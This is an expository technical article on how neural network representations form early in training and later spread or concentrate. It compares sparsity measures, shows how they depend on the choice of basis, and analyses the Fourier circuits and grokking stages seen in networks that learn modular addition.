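# Early structure formation and later redistribution across features in neural network training

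## Features, components and how to measure spread

A neural network's internal representation of its inputs changes during training. In some runs, a representation good enough for the task forms early and uses only a few features, directions or components. Later, after most of the gain in performance, it spreads over more of them. In other runs, the representation starts out broad and then narrows. Researchers have reported such sequences both in tiny networks that do clock arithmetic and in language models, usually with different measurements and terms.

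In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with 1.34 billion parameters. The training data was an artificial knowledge graph, a collection of invented facts linked by logical rules. They tracked the model's last hidden state, the vector it uses to predict the next token. At the start, the largest 5 percent of that vector's coordinates held about 27.5 percent of its energy (the sum of the squared entries). By step 1,300 the share had risen to about 31.8 percent, while accuracy had risen from near 10 percent to above 60. By step 5,000 the share had fallen back to about 27.8 percent, while accuracy held at roughly 75 percent.

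Formation is the stage in which a task-relevant representation first becomes measurable. Redistribution is a later change in how many units, or which units, carry that representation. These definitions are difficult to apply mainly because "unit" can mean a coordinate, a frequency, a feature or a component.

### Background

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's parameters at one training step. To see how a representation changes, researchers run the same inputs through a series of checkpoints and compare the activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. At each layer, the activations form a vector. The central vector in a transformer is the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. The layers are made up of components called attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and blocks of neurons,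 which process each position separately.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a word being French. Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the activation vector extends further along this direction when the feature is more strongly present. The direction does not necessarily coincide with a single coordinate.

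A space of d dimensions can hold at most d features if their directions are all perpendicular. In superposition, a network stores more features than the space has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. For example, three features can share a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart, but a feature active at strength 1 then adds a false reading of −0.5 along each of the other two. This interference does little harm when features are rare, because two of them seldom occur together.

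Superposition makes single neurons hard to interpret because each neuron takes part in many features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that is trained to separate these features. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) give the standard form in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of non-negative numbers, f(x) = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc), where σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = W_dec·f(x) + b_dec. Training minimizes the squared error between x and x̂ while encouraging f(x) to have few active entries. The columns of W_dec form a dictionary of directions, which researchers treat as candidate features. These are estimates, since a second SAE trained on the same activations with a different dictionary size yields a different set.

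Grokking and progress measures come from the study of small arithmetic tasks, above all modular addition, in which a network learns the remainder of x + y after division by a fixed number p (on a clock, p is 12). A network trained on only part of the table of sums may fit that part quickly, fail on the other sums for a long time, and then begin to answer them correctly. This late generalization is called grokking. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to a competition between reducing the loss and weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Accuracy on the unseen sums gives little information about the long period before it rises. A progress measure is a quantity that changes during that period. For modular addition, one candidate is the strength of certain waves in the weights, since trained networks encode the number x through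 values such as cos(2πkx/p), where the whole number k is the frequency.

### Four meanings of redistribution

Studies of these dynamics apply similar words to changes that have little to do with each other.

Jin and colleagues measured whether the energy of an activation vector spreads over more coordinates. Their statistic depends only on the sizes of the entries, so it does not show which features those entries encode.

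More features, or more frequencies, may come to share a task, but their number depends on whether they are counted within each neuron or across the whole network. He and colleagues trained a network with 512 hidden neurons on addition modulo 23, a task that offers 11 distinct frequencies. Every neuron settled on a single frequency, the most concentrated result possible, while the 512 neurons together covered all 11. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Symmetry without a manifold*, handle this ambiguity by counting frequencies both across the network's whole input layer and within each neuron.

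A function may also move from one component to another, or a second component may start performing it alongside the first. Suppose one attention head copies names from earlier in the text at step 10,000, and a different head does so instead at step 20,000. The function has moved, but the number of heads performing it is still one.

Finally, a general detector may break into narrower ones. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a dictionary entry for punctuation marks that is replaced by separate entries for commas, periods and question marks. This is called feature splitting, and it can happen without any change in the network under study. When they trained SAEs of increasing size on one small, finished model, the small dictionaries tended to capture broad concepts and the larger ones split them. Anyone claiming that features split during training therefore has to rule out a change in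 the dictionary as the cause.

The number of features, their spread over coordinates, and feature splitting are different things, so a result about a change in one is not a result about the others. Suppose a two-dimensional network has one feature along the diagonal (1, 1), so its energy lies equally on both coordinates. If the network then acquires a second feature along (1, −1) for a different set of inputs, the number of features doubles, but the spread over coordinates for any single input stays the same. Feature splitting can occur without any change in the activations, because it happens in a dictionary fitted to them afterwards.

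A more basic problem is that measures of concentration don't change when a function moves completely from one component to another. A core requirement in Hurley and Rickard's *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) is that reordering the entries of a list must not change its sparsity, and every measure in the next part meets it. If a function moves from head A to head B, the shares change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and each measure gives the same value for both. Detecting the move requires comparing which heads carry the function at the two checkpoints. Duplication does change the measures, because it turns (1, 0) into something like (0.5, 0.5).

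### Formulas for concentration and spread

Each measure starts from a total divided among n units, with shares p₁, …, pₙ that sum to 1. For a single activation vector h, pᵢ is usually unit i's share of the energy, hᵢ² / Σⱼhⱼ². The table gives each measure's formula, whether it rises or falls as the shares spread out, and its value for three sets of shares over four units.

| Measure | Formula | As the representation spreads | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | Equal shares |
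|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k energy (here the top 25%, one unit of four) | sum of the largest k% of the shares | falls | 1 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σpᵢ² | rises | 1 | 1.92 | 4 |
| Inverse participation ratio | Σpᵢ² | falls | 1 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Effective rank (entropy-based count) | exp(−Σpᵢ ln pᵢ) | rises | 1 | 2.56 | 4 |
| Gini coefficient | Σ(2i − n − 1)p₍ᵢ₎ / n, shares sorted from smallest to largest | falls | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0 |

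The participation ratio is a soft count of units. For the middle column, the squared shares are 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, which sum to 0.52, so the participation ratio is 1/0.52, or 1.92. The inverse participation ratio is the sum, 0.52, and the similar names often lead to sign errors. Physicists use the inverse ratio to measure how localized a quantum excitation is. *Memory preservation and cooperative shielding in complex quantum networks* (2025) gives its limits as 1/n for complete spread and 1 for perfect localization.

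The entropy-based count for the same shares is higher, at 2.56, because it gives small shares more weight. The three shares of 0.1 contribute 73 percent of the entropy but only 6 percent of the sum of squares. Both counts are 4 when the shares are equal and 1 when one unit has the entire share. Between those extremes, the participation ratio mostly reflects the largest units.

This difference can determine whether a study reports redistribution. For example, a representation might start with shares of (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) and end with (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The participation ratio stays the same because the squared shares sum to 0.52 in both cases. The entropy-based count rises from 1.96 to 2.56 and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.55 to 0.45, both of which indicate spread. The share of the top unit rises from 0.6 to 0.7, which indicates concentration. All of these measurements are correct, because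 the largest unit gained share while two idle units began to contribute. A trend that appears on only one measure may reflect a mixed change like this one.

The Gini coefficient also differs from the two counts in how it responds to duplicated and empty units. Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures of sparsity against six properties they considered desirable, and only the Gini coefficient had all six. One property is that copying the whole list should leave the result unchanged. If every unit in (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) splits into two equal halves, the Gini coefficient stays at 0.45, while the participation ratio doubles to 3.85. Another is that adding an empty unit should increase sparsity. Adding a fifth unit with a share of zero raises the Gini coefficient to 0.56, while the participation ratio stays at 1.92. Hurley and Rickard count both behaviors in the Gini coefficient's favor, but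 they are awkward for studying redistribution. The coefficient does not change when all units are duplicated evenly, and it makes a dictionary with many unused entries look more concentrated than a smaller one with the same active entries.

Definitions also differ in whether they use squared values (energies) or absolute values. *Information Flow in Interaction Networks* (2011) defines the participation ratio with absolute values, as (Σ|xᵢ|)² / Σxᵢ². By this definition, a vector with energy shares of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) scores 3.19, compared with 1.92 on energies. The Gini coefficient also indicates a more even spread on absolute values, which Jin and colleagues use, falling from 0.45 on energies to 0.22.

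The measures so far apply to a single list of numbers, but effective rank was originally defined for a matrix, such as a table of activations with one row per input. The matrix's singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … give its extent along successive perpendicular directions. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, divide each singular value by their sum and take the exponential of the entropy of the resulting shares. The result lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and it equals the rank only when all the nonzero singular values are equal. The participation ratio also has a matrix version, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the same perpendicular directions. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that this version is strongly biased when there are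 few inputs or neurons.

Later authors have applied the name "effective rank" to several different quantities, so two studies that report a rising effective rank may not have measured the same thing. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) defines the shares as proportions of variance. Variances are the squares of singular values once the mean has been subtracted, so the ratios between them are larger. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, computed both versions on one middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 1,024-dimensional activations. The entropy over singular values gave 120, while the entropy over variances gave only 1.06 because a single direction carried 99.5 percent of the variance. Jin and colleagues use the name for the entropy-based count over the squared coordinates of one vector, divided by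 the number of coordinates.

A measured level of spread also means little without a baseline. For a long vector of independent Gaussian noise, the largest 5 percent of the coordinates hold about 0.28 of the energy, the participation ratio is about a third of the number of coordinates, and the entropy-based count is about 0.48 of that number. Jin and colleagues report 0.275 at the beginning of training and 0.278 at the end, which is what noise would give. Only accuracy, not this measure, distinguishes the trained network's last hidden state from the untrained one's. The informative part of their curve is the rise to 0.318 in between.

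### The choice of basis

Measures of spread depend on the coordinates used to describe a vector, and there are infinitely many choices. The vector (1, 0) has a participation ratio of 1 and a Gini coefficient of 0.5. In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same vector becomes (0.71, 0.71), with energy shares of one half each. Its participation ratio is then 2 and its Gini coefficient is 0, even though the network has learned nothing. In 1,024 dimensions, a suitable rotation can raise the participation ratio from 1 to 1,024.

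Such rotations can be applied to transformers in practice. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models in four-bit arithmetic, multiplies the activations between blocks by a rotation matrix and builds the reverse rotation into the weights that read them, which leaves the model's output unchanged. Two models can therefore produce the same output for every input and still differ widely in how many coordinates hold their activation energy. A random rotation would bring the top-5-percent energy of almost any long vector to the noise level of 0.28, however concentrated the vector was before. On the residual stream, top-k energy thus measures alignment with the coordinate axes, which is worth measuring only if those axes are meaningful.

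Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that some individual coordinates of the residual stream have special significance in real models, although in theory none should. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales updates dimension by dimension and so treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. A LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation by reporting that the special coordinates did not appear when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam. Coordinate measures on an Adam-trained model can therefore be informative, but part of what they capture may come from the optimizer rather than the task.

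Some bases are better justified than others. Inside a block of neurons, the activation function acts on each coordinate separately, so a rotation would change what the block computes. This makes the neurons a natural set of units. In modular addition, the structure of the task makes frequencies the natural units. Where no basis is clearly preferable, one can compare several. *A Basis-Dependent Kernel for Learning Quantum Phases of Matter* (2026) does this in physics by evaluating the inverse participation ratio of a quantum state in several physically motivated bases and using the resulting profile as data.

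Measures built on a matrix's spectrum avoid this difficulty because, as Roy and Vetterli prove, a rotation does not change the effective rank. But they measure how spread out a collection of vectors is, not how many coordinates each vector occupies. A single vector always has an effective rank of 1, and only a collection can have a higher one. Suppose a network at first maps two inputs to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and later maps both to (0.71, 0.71). The coordinate participation ratio of each vector rises from 1 to 2, while the effective rank of the pair falls from 2 to 1. The representation has spread across coordinates, but it no longer distinguishes the two inputs.

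A count of active dictionary features depends on the dictionary, above all on its size. The choice of axes doesn't affect the count, because applying the same rotation to the activations and the SAE's weights leaves every entry of f(x) unchanged.

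## Frequencies in networks that learn modular addition

Networks trained on modular addition usually use many frequencies, and their training equations are simple enough to show where those frequencies come from. It is less clear whether this is redistribution, which would require a network to solve the task with a few frequencies first and add others later.

### How waves turn addition into rotation

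The numbers from 0 to p − 1 can be placed at equal distances around a circle, with x at the angle 2πx/p. Adding y then means turning through a further 2πy/p. A full turn leads back to the start, just as the remainder returns to 0 when a sum reaches p. A wave of frequency k puts x at the angle 2πkx/p, so each step is k times as long. If p is prime, the p points stay distinct for every k from 1 to p − 1, although their order can change. Frequencies k and p − k differ only in the direction of rotation, which leaves (p − 1)/2 distinct frequencies, or 56 for p = 113.

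A network can represent x by the pair cos ωx and sin ωx, where ω = 2πk/p. It can compute the rotation from products, since cos(ω(x + y)) = cos ωx · cos ωy − sin ωx · sin ωy. It can then give each candidate answer c the score cos(ω(x + y − c)), which is 1 for the correct remainder and lower for every other candidate. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) bases its analysis of sums with more than two terms on this rule.

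One frequency is therefore enough in principle, but its margin, the gap in score between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer, is tiny. For p = 113 it is 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015. Every frequency has the same margin, but the highest-scoring wrong answers differ. For k = 1 they are the two numbers next to the right answer. For k = 15 they are the numbers 15 places away, because 15 × 15 is one less than 2 × 113. Averaging these two frequencies raises the margin to about 0.086, more than fifty times as much, and the highest-scoring wrong answers are now 7 and 8 places away. With all 56 frequencies, the cosines for any wrong answer sum to exactly −1/2, so their average is −1/112 and the margin is 1 + 1/112, or about 1.01. A network with one frequency would need scores about 650 times as large to reach the same margin.

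Real neurons compute this score only approximately. In the two-layer network that He and colleagues study, a neuron adds an input weight for x to an input weight for y, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by an output weight for each candidate c. After training, the input weights follow a cosine wave with some phase φ, and the output weights follow a wave of the same frequency with phase 2φ. If the nonlinear function is squaring, the neuron's contribution to candidate c is proportional to

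cos²(ω(x − y)/2) · [cos(ω(x + y − c)) + 2cos(ωc + 2φ) + cos(ω(x + y + c) + 4φ)].

The first term in the brackets is the desired score. The other two depend on φ and cancel when neurons of the same frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle.

The factor in front of the brackets doesn't cancel, which gives a second reason for using several frequencies. With p = 113 and k = 1, it falls to about 0.0002 when x and y differ by 56, so the neuron contributes almost nothing for such pairs. Other frequencies are weak at other differences. The factor still affects the combined output when all frequencies are present. He et al. prove that this output has two false peaks, at 2x and 2y, each half as high as the peak at the correct answer, x + y.

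They also measured the benefit of more frequencies by constructing networks for p = 23 with 128 neurons of fixed size and varying only the number of frequencies. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four, 3 × 10⁻⁸ with eight and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11. Phases also mattered, since the loss was 4.82 with all 11 frequencies but phases confined to a fifth of the circle. They built these networks by hand, so the losses indicate which solution is efficient but not how training reaches it.

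The squaring is less artificial than it may look. He and colleagues trained a network with ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and then swapped in other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed perfect with x², the absolute value and the exponential, but fell to about 4 percent, roughly chance, with x and x³. The solution needs a function with an even part, because that part supplies the products in the rotation formula.

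### From random weights to one frequency per neuron

The theory of how training finds this solution assumes that the weights start out random and very small. The network's scores are then close to zero, so it assigns a probability of about 1/p to every answer, whatever the input. As long as this holds, each neuron's error signal doesn't depend on the other neurons, so the neurons develop independently.

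The frequencies within a neuron are independent too. A random set of weights is a mixture of all frequencies, each with an input amplitude α, an output amplitude β and two phases. What matters about the phases is the misalignment D, the difference between twice the input phase and the output phase. For training on the complete addition table with the squaring function, He and colleagues derive approximate equations for each frequency:

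- dα/dt ≈ 2p · αβ · cos D
- dβ/dt ≈ p · α² · cos D
- dD/dt ≈ −p · (4β − α²/β) · sin D

The equations for each frequency contain no quantity from any other frequency, so the "competition" between frequencies is a race in which none slows another down.

Each frequency aligns before its amplitudes grow much. The third equation drives D toward zero, and the first two make the amplitudes grow once D is below 90 degrees. If α and β start out equal, a conservation law implies that sin D shrinks by a factor of R(2R² − 1), where R is the ratio of β to its starting value. A frequency that starts 90 degrees out of alignment is only about 4 degrees out when its output amplitude has doubled. The weights are still small at that point, so the network has barely begun to produce useful answers.

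Growth then favors the frequency with the larger amplitude. For an aligned frequency with α = √2 · β, the second equation becomes dβ/dt = 2pβ², so the growth rate increases with amplitude. Suppose one frequency starts with an amplitude 10 percent larger than another's. When the larger amplitude has grown a hundredfold, the smaller has grown only tenfold. The larger is then 11 times the smaller, and the weaker frequency has less than 1 percent of the stronger one's energy. This calculation holds only while the weights are small, but by the time they no longer are, the neuron is already close to a single frequency.

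He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the starting amplitudes and phases decide which frequency wins. In their experiments, the winning frequency typically began with a comparatively large amplitude and a small misalignment. Their proof covers a narrower case, in which all frequencies start with equal amplitudes and the one with the smallest misalignment wins with high probability. The proofs about alignment make the further simplifying assumption that each neuron starts with only one frequency.

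With ReLU, a neuron that already has a feature can spread slightly beyond its initial frequency. A neuron that He and colleagues started at frequency 1 had developed small amplitudes at frequencies 3 and 5 in its input weights after 30,000 steps. In their theory, this leakage falls with the square of the multiple, so the third multiple receives about a ninth as much as the main frequency.

This account assumes that waves are the right way to describe the weights, whereas Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) derive the waves from the training data in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. For a fixed first number x, they tabulate how often each second number y occurs with each answer z. If the training data contains the complete addition table, only the entries where z = x + y are nonzero. Multiplying a list of weights by this table of frequencies shifts the list around the circle by x places and scales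 it by a constant. A shifted wave is the same wave with a different phase, so shifts never mix one frequency with another. These tables, which the researchers call probability signatures, determine the largest terms in the early gradient, so each frequency develops separately.

To test the simplified equations, Wang and colleagues ran them alongside real training for p = 7, with 50 neurons starting from the same weights in both. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted the right one for 93 percent of those. Guessing would be right about a third of the time, since p = 7 has only three distinct frequencies. For XOR, a task that compares two numbers bit by bit, the method predicted from the data tables that neurons would develop Hadamard patterns, which consist of +1s and −1s. Neurons with these patterns did emerge in training.

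Single-frequency neurons are also a special case of a more general result. A group is a set with a reversible way of combining its elements, such as the rotations and reflections of a square. Its irreducible representations are the basic patterns that make up any function on the group, and for modular addition they are the waves. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that, for every finite group, each neuron in a two-layer network almost surely converges to one irreducible representation (together with its mirror image). This includes groups where the order of combination matters. In those groups a pattern can have a matrix of coefficients, which training reduces to rank one, the simplest nonzero form. When order does not matter, as in addition, random starting weights spread the neurons evenly over all the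 nontrivial patterns.

### Coverage without a concentrated stage

The mechanism described so far concentrates each neuron's energy on fewer frequencies. For p = 23, a random neuron's energy over the 11 frequencies has a participation ratio of about 6, and training reduces it to about 1. Across the network, the frequencies are broadly spread both before and after training. The random weights contain all 11 in similar amounts, and the 512 neurons in the trained network of He and colleagues still cover all of them.

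Chance alone would give this coverage. If each neuron settles independently on a random frequency, each frequency gets about 47 of the 512 neurons on average, and the probability that any frequency gets none is negligible. He et al. assume exactly the same number of neurons for every frequency in their analysis of the trained network, but describe this as an idealization that random initialization approximately satisfies.

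Li and colleagues found a similar result in a larger experiment. They trained a network on sums of four numbers modulo 47, using half of the roughly 4.9 million possible inputs. They used 2,944 neurons because their theory guarantees that this width is enough to reach the largest possible margin. For k numbers modulo p, the sufficient width is 2²ᵏ⁻² · (p − 1), which is 64 × 46 here. In the optimal solution, every neuron has a single frequency and every frequency occurs. The trained network matched this, as nearly every neuron had a single frequency and the neurons were spread almost evenly over all 23 frequencies.

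That result is weaker evidence for coordination between neurons than it appears, because neurons with no influence on one another would also produce a nearly even split. An exactly even split would give each frequency 128 neurons, and assigning frequencies to neurons independently at random would usually give counts within about 11 of that number. The margin theory describes only the best end state, which a network could reach by adding frequencies one at a time or by developing all of them together.

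Some neurons grow earlier than others and dominate the network's output for a while, but any resulting concentration on a few frequencies would be slight in a wide network. If the first 26 of the 512 neurons to grow had random frequencies, they would already cover about ten of the 11 on average. A stronger imbalance can occur with the squaring function, where He and colleagues report that a few neurons with well-aligned starting phases can grow so fast that the others never develop properly. No spread across frequencies follows this imbalance, which is a failure of training that they fix by normalizing the gradient.

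The standard setup, a wide network with small random starting weights, does not show redistribution across frequencies. Each neuron's eventual frequency depends on its starting weights, and the spread across the network is the sum of these separate outcomes. Training on only part of the addition table adds a later stage in which weight decay removes leftover frequencies, but this also concentrates each neuron on fewer frequencies.

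### Frequencies learned one after another

Networks learn frequencies one after another when some are stronger than others in the data. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of two-layer networks from very small weights as a repetition of two steps. At first, most neurons are dormant, with weights too small to affect the output. In the first step, each dormant neuron turns toward the direction that best correlates with the remaining error, while its size hardly changes, until one neuron grows large enough to become active. In the second step, the active neurons adjust together until the loss stops falling. This changes the remaining error, and with it the best direction for the neurons that are still dormant. The resulting loss curve has long plateaus separated by sudden drops.

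To apply this to modular addition, Kunin and colleagues represented each number a by taking a template of p values and shifting it by a places. The usual setup instead represents a as a list of zeros with a single 1 in position a. The template is a sum of waves, and their amplitudes determine the order in which the network learns their frequencies. Dormant neurons first turn toward the strongest frequency. Once the network has learned that frequency, the remaining error no longer contains it, and neurons that are still dormant turn toward the second strongest.

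Their experiment used p = 20, 18 neurons and a template with amplitudes of 10 at frequency 1, 5 at frequency 3 and 2.5 at frequency 5. The network learned the frequencies in that order, and its output spectrum followed the theoretical curve closely. In the theory, each frequency contributes its squared amplitude divided by p to the loss, which gives the following values for this template.

| Frequencies learned | Remaining loss | Participation ratio of the output's energy over frequencies |
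|---|---|---|
| None | 6.56 | – |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.31 | 1.47 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 0 | 1.62 |

The first frequency removes 76 percent of the loss, and the later ones bring smaller gains while the representation spreads. This fits the pattern of early formation and later spread well. However, the representation spreads by adding new groups of neurons, while the group at frequency 1 keeps its function. The participation ratio understates the change because the late frequencies carry little energy, so it rises only from 1 to 1.62 while the number of frequencies triples.

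The delay between the steps depends strongly on amplitude. The theory's lower bound on this delay has a term proportional to the inverse cube of the amplitude, so halving the amplitude makes that term eight times as large. Small differences in the data can therefore produce long plateaus.

The usual one-hot input contains every nonzero frequency with the same amplitude, so the theory gives no frequency priority over another. Any remaining order must come from the random starting weights. The sequence in the template experiment is therefore evidence about data whose frequencies have unequal amplitudes, and it doesn't show that an ordinary modular-addition network learns its many frequencies one at a time. Kunin and colleagues also caution that loss curves in practice are not always visibly stepwise, and their theory covers only two-layer networks.

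### Repulsion between similar neurons

Neurons could also spread over frequencies because they influence each other. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) divides training into three stages. At first, only the output layer learns, using the hidden neurons' random features. Then each hidden neuron learns independently by climbing an energy function, which measures how well its activations predict the answer. For modular addition with odd p, every peak of this function is a single frequency and all the peaks have the same height, so again no frequency has priority. Neurons begin to interact in the third stage, once the hidden neurons have moved away from their random starting weights.

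Tian's repulsion theorem concerns these interactions. The training signal for a neuron combines its own pattern of activations over the data with a weighted sum of the other neurons' patterns. The weights come from the inverse of a matrix that records how much the patterns overlap. For example, if two neurons' patterns have equal length and overlap s, and weight decay is very small, the signal for the first neuron depends on its own pattern minus s times the second neuron's. The second neuron has no influence when s is 0, but when s is 0.9, the subtraction removes most of the shared part and the first neuron learns mainly from what distinguishes it. With more neurons, the same rule applies to the overlap that remains between each pair after accounting for all the others.

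*Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (Xu, 2026) tested the theorem in Tian's setup, with p = 71, 2,048 neurons and 40 percent of the addition table as training data. At several points in training, Xu took the 200 most similar pairs of neurons and checked whether the interaction had the predicted sign. With the squaring function, agreement rose from 86.5 percent at epoch 50 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) to 98.5 percent at epoch 300. With ReLU, it reached 100 percent by epoch 500. Xu concludes that the repulsion mechanism holds for both functions.

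The test supports little of that conclusion. The sign rule is an algebraic identity for the inverse of an overlap matrix, so it holds at every step of training, including the first. Agreement below 100 percent must come from numerical error, and its rise doesn't show when repulsion begins to matter. Xu's other measurements give little sign that similar neurons separate. With the squaring function, the median similarity of the 200 closest pairs rose from 0.20 to 0.64 between epochs 50 and 300. The 200 pairs may not have been the same at both epochs, however, and repulsion may have kept the similarity from rising further. Checking whether it did would require comparing the run with one that lacks the interaction term.

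Xu also found that, with the squaring function, the weight updates collapsed onto two main directions around epoch 174, and suggested that repulsion caused this. The collapse did not occur with ReLU, where the sign rule also holds, so it is not a general sign of repulsion.

Another of Tian's theorems is more relevant to redistribution. If the hidden neurons have learned only some of the frequencies, the training signal changes so that the energy function has peaks only at the missing ones. Neurons that develop later would then learn the missing frequencies. The network would thus learn some frequencies before others, and unlike the sequence in the template experiment, this one would not require unequal frequencies in the data. The proof assumes the squaring function, and Xu did not test the theorem.

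The effect of redistribution should depend on the network's width. For p = 71 there are 35 frequencies, and if neurons chose among them independently, it would take about 145 neurons, on average, to cover every frequency. A network of 2,048 neurons would therefore be unlikely to miss any, while a network of 70 would miss between four and five by chance. If counts at successive checkpoints showed late neurons settling on exactly those missing frequencies, that would be evidence of redistribution that initialization alone could not explain.

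## The Fourier circuit before, during and after grokking

When a transformer trains on only part of the addition table, its representation usually becomes concentrated in a few frequencies later in training. These frequencies form while accuracy on the held-out sums is still poor, and most of the rest of the representation then disappears. The standard account comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 sums modulo 113, with a weight decay of 1. The network had four attention heads, 512 neurons and an embedding table that gave each number a learned vector of 128 entries. It soon answered every training sum correctly, but its accuracy on the other sums approached 100 percent only after about 10,000 epochs.

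### The key frequencies

The trained embedding had appreciable size at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later layers significantly used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues call these five the key frequencies. For each of 433 of the 512 neurons, one key frequency explained more than 85 percent of the variance in activations. The matrix that turns neuron activations into scores for the candidate answers had almost exactly ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. A weighted sum of the five waves cos(ω(x + y − c)) accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the scores, so the network used the same rotation rule as the two-layer networks, but with far fewer frequencies.

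The network might not use its periodic weights, so the researchers deleted frequencies from the scores and measured the loss again. Deleting any key frequency raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency did not raise it. When they deleted everything except the key frequencies, the test loss fell by 70 percent, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. When they instead removed the ten key directions from the neuron activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess. Four more runs with different random seeds showed the same pattern, each with a different set of three or four key frequencies.

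### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues turned these deletions into two progress measures by applying them to checkpoints throughout training. To compute one of them, the restricted loss, they wrote the scores as a sum of waves in x and y and deleted everything except a constant and the terms cos(ω(x + y)) and sin(ω(x + y)) at the key frequencies. The restricted loss is the loss the network would have with the Fourier solution alone.

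The excluded loss is the loss on the training sums after only the key frequencies are deleted. Memorized answers should be spread over all frequencies, so deleting five of them should raise the loss only slightly. A high excluded loss therefore means that the network depends on the key frequencies even for the training sums. As the Fourier solution develops, the restricted loss should fall and the excluded loss should rise.

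| Stage | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Gini coefficient over frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls with the training loss | roughly flat |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | high | begins to fall | rises | rises slowly |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off | rises sharply |

Training and test loss both stay nearly flat during the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, while the network comes to rely on the key frequencies for its training sums. Deleting the other frequencies during this period improved its accuracy, which means the network contained a working solution before it had lost the memorized one. Test accuracy jumps during cleanup, when the representation concentrates. Memorization was complete by about epoch 1,400 in all five runs, but the timing of the two later stages varied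 with the seed.

Researchers can identify the key frequencies only in the finished network, so calculating the excluded loss for those frequencies earlier in training relies on hindsight. To avoid this, Nanda and colleagues also computed the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies separately and took the largest value. The curves looked broadly similar.

### What weight decay removes

Nanda and colleagues link both circuit formation and cleanup to weight decay. Their cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so a network with perfect training accuracy can always lower it further by enlarging its scores. Weight decay counteracts this by shrinking the weights, which settle where the two effects balance. The Fourier solution reaches a given training loss with smaller weights than memorization does, so training shifts the network toward it. Once the Fourier part fits the training sums by itself,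 the memorized part adds to the weight penalty while contributing little to the fit, so weight decay removes it.

Their run without weight decay supports this. The network never generalized, and its excluded loss did not rise, so the Fourier solution apparently never formed. The amount of data also matters, because memorizing more sums takes larger weights, while the Fourier solution needs weights of about the same size. Modulo 53, 30 percent of the table is only about 840 sums, and networks trained on them never generalized at a weight decay of 1 but did at 5. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a public release of checkpoints from two similar transformers, includes one that trained on 1,404 sums modulo 53. It passed 90 percent test accuracy at epoch 1,637 with a weight decay of only 1.

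He and colleagues followed the balance between the loss gradient and weight decay in a two-layer network, using 75 percent of the sums modulo 23 and a weight decay of 2. They also find three stages, but divide them differently:

- **Memorization.** The loss gradient dominates and the weights grow quickly. Test accuracy reaches about 70 percent, but only because the network gives x + y and y + x the same answer. It fails on every sum that it has seen in neither order. By step 2,200, neurons have begun to favor one frequency each, with noise at the others.
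- **Fast cleanup.** The gradient keeps enlarging each neuron's leading frequency while weight decay prunes the others. Test loss drops sharply.
- **Slow cleanup.** After about step 10,000 the gradient is so weak that weight decay acts almost alone. The weights shrink, and test accuracy creeps toward 100 percent.

In this account, the memorized solution is already a noisy Fourier solution, so circuit formation overlaps with memorization. In the transformer, the sum of squared weights fell during both circuit formation and cleanup, whereas in the two-layer network the weights were still growing when the test loss dropped. Weight decay can therefore prune the unneeded frequencies without reducing the overall size of the weights.

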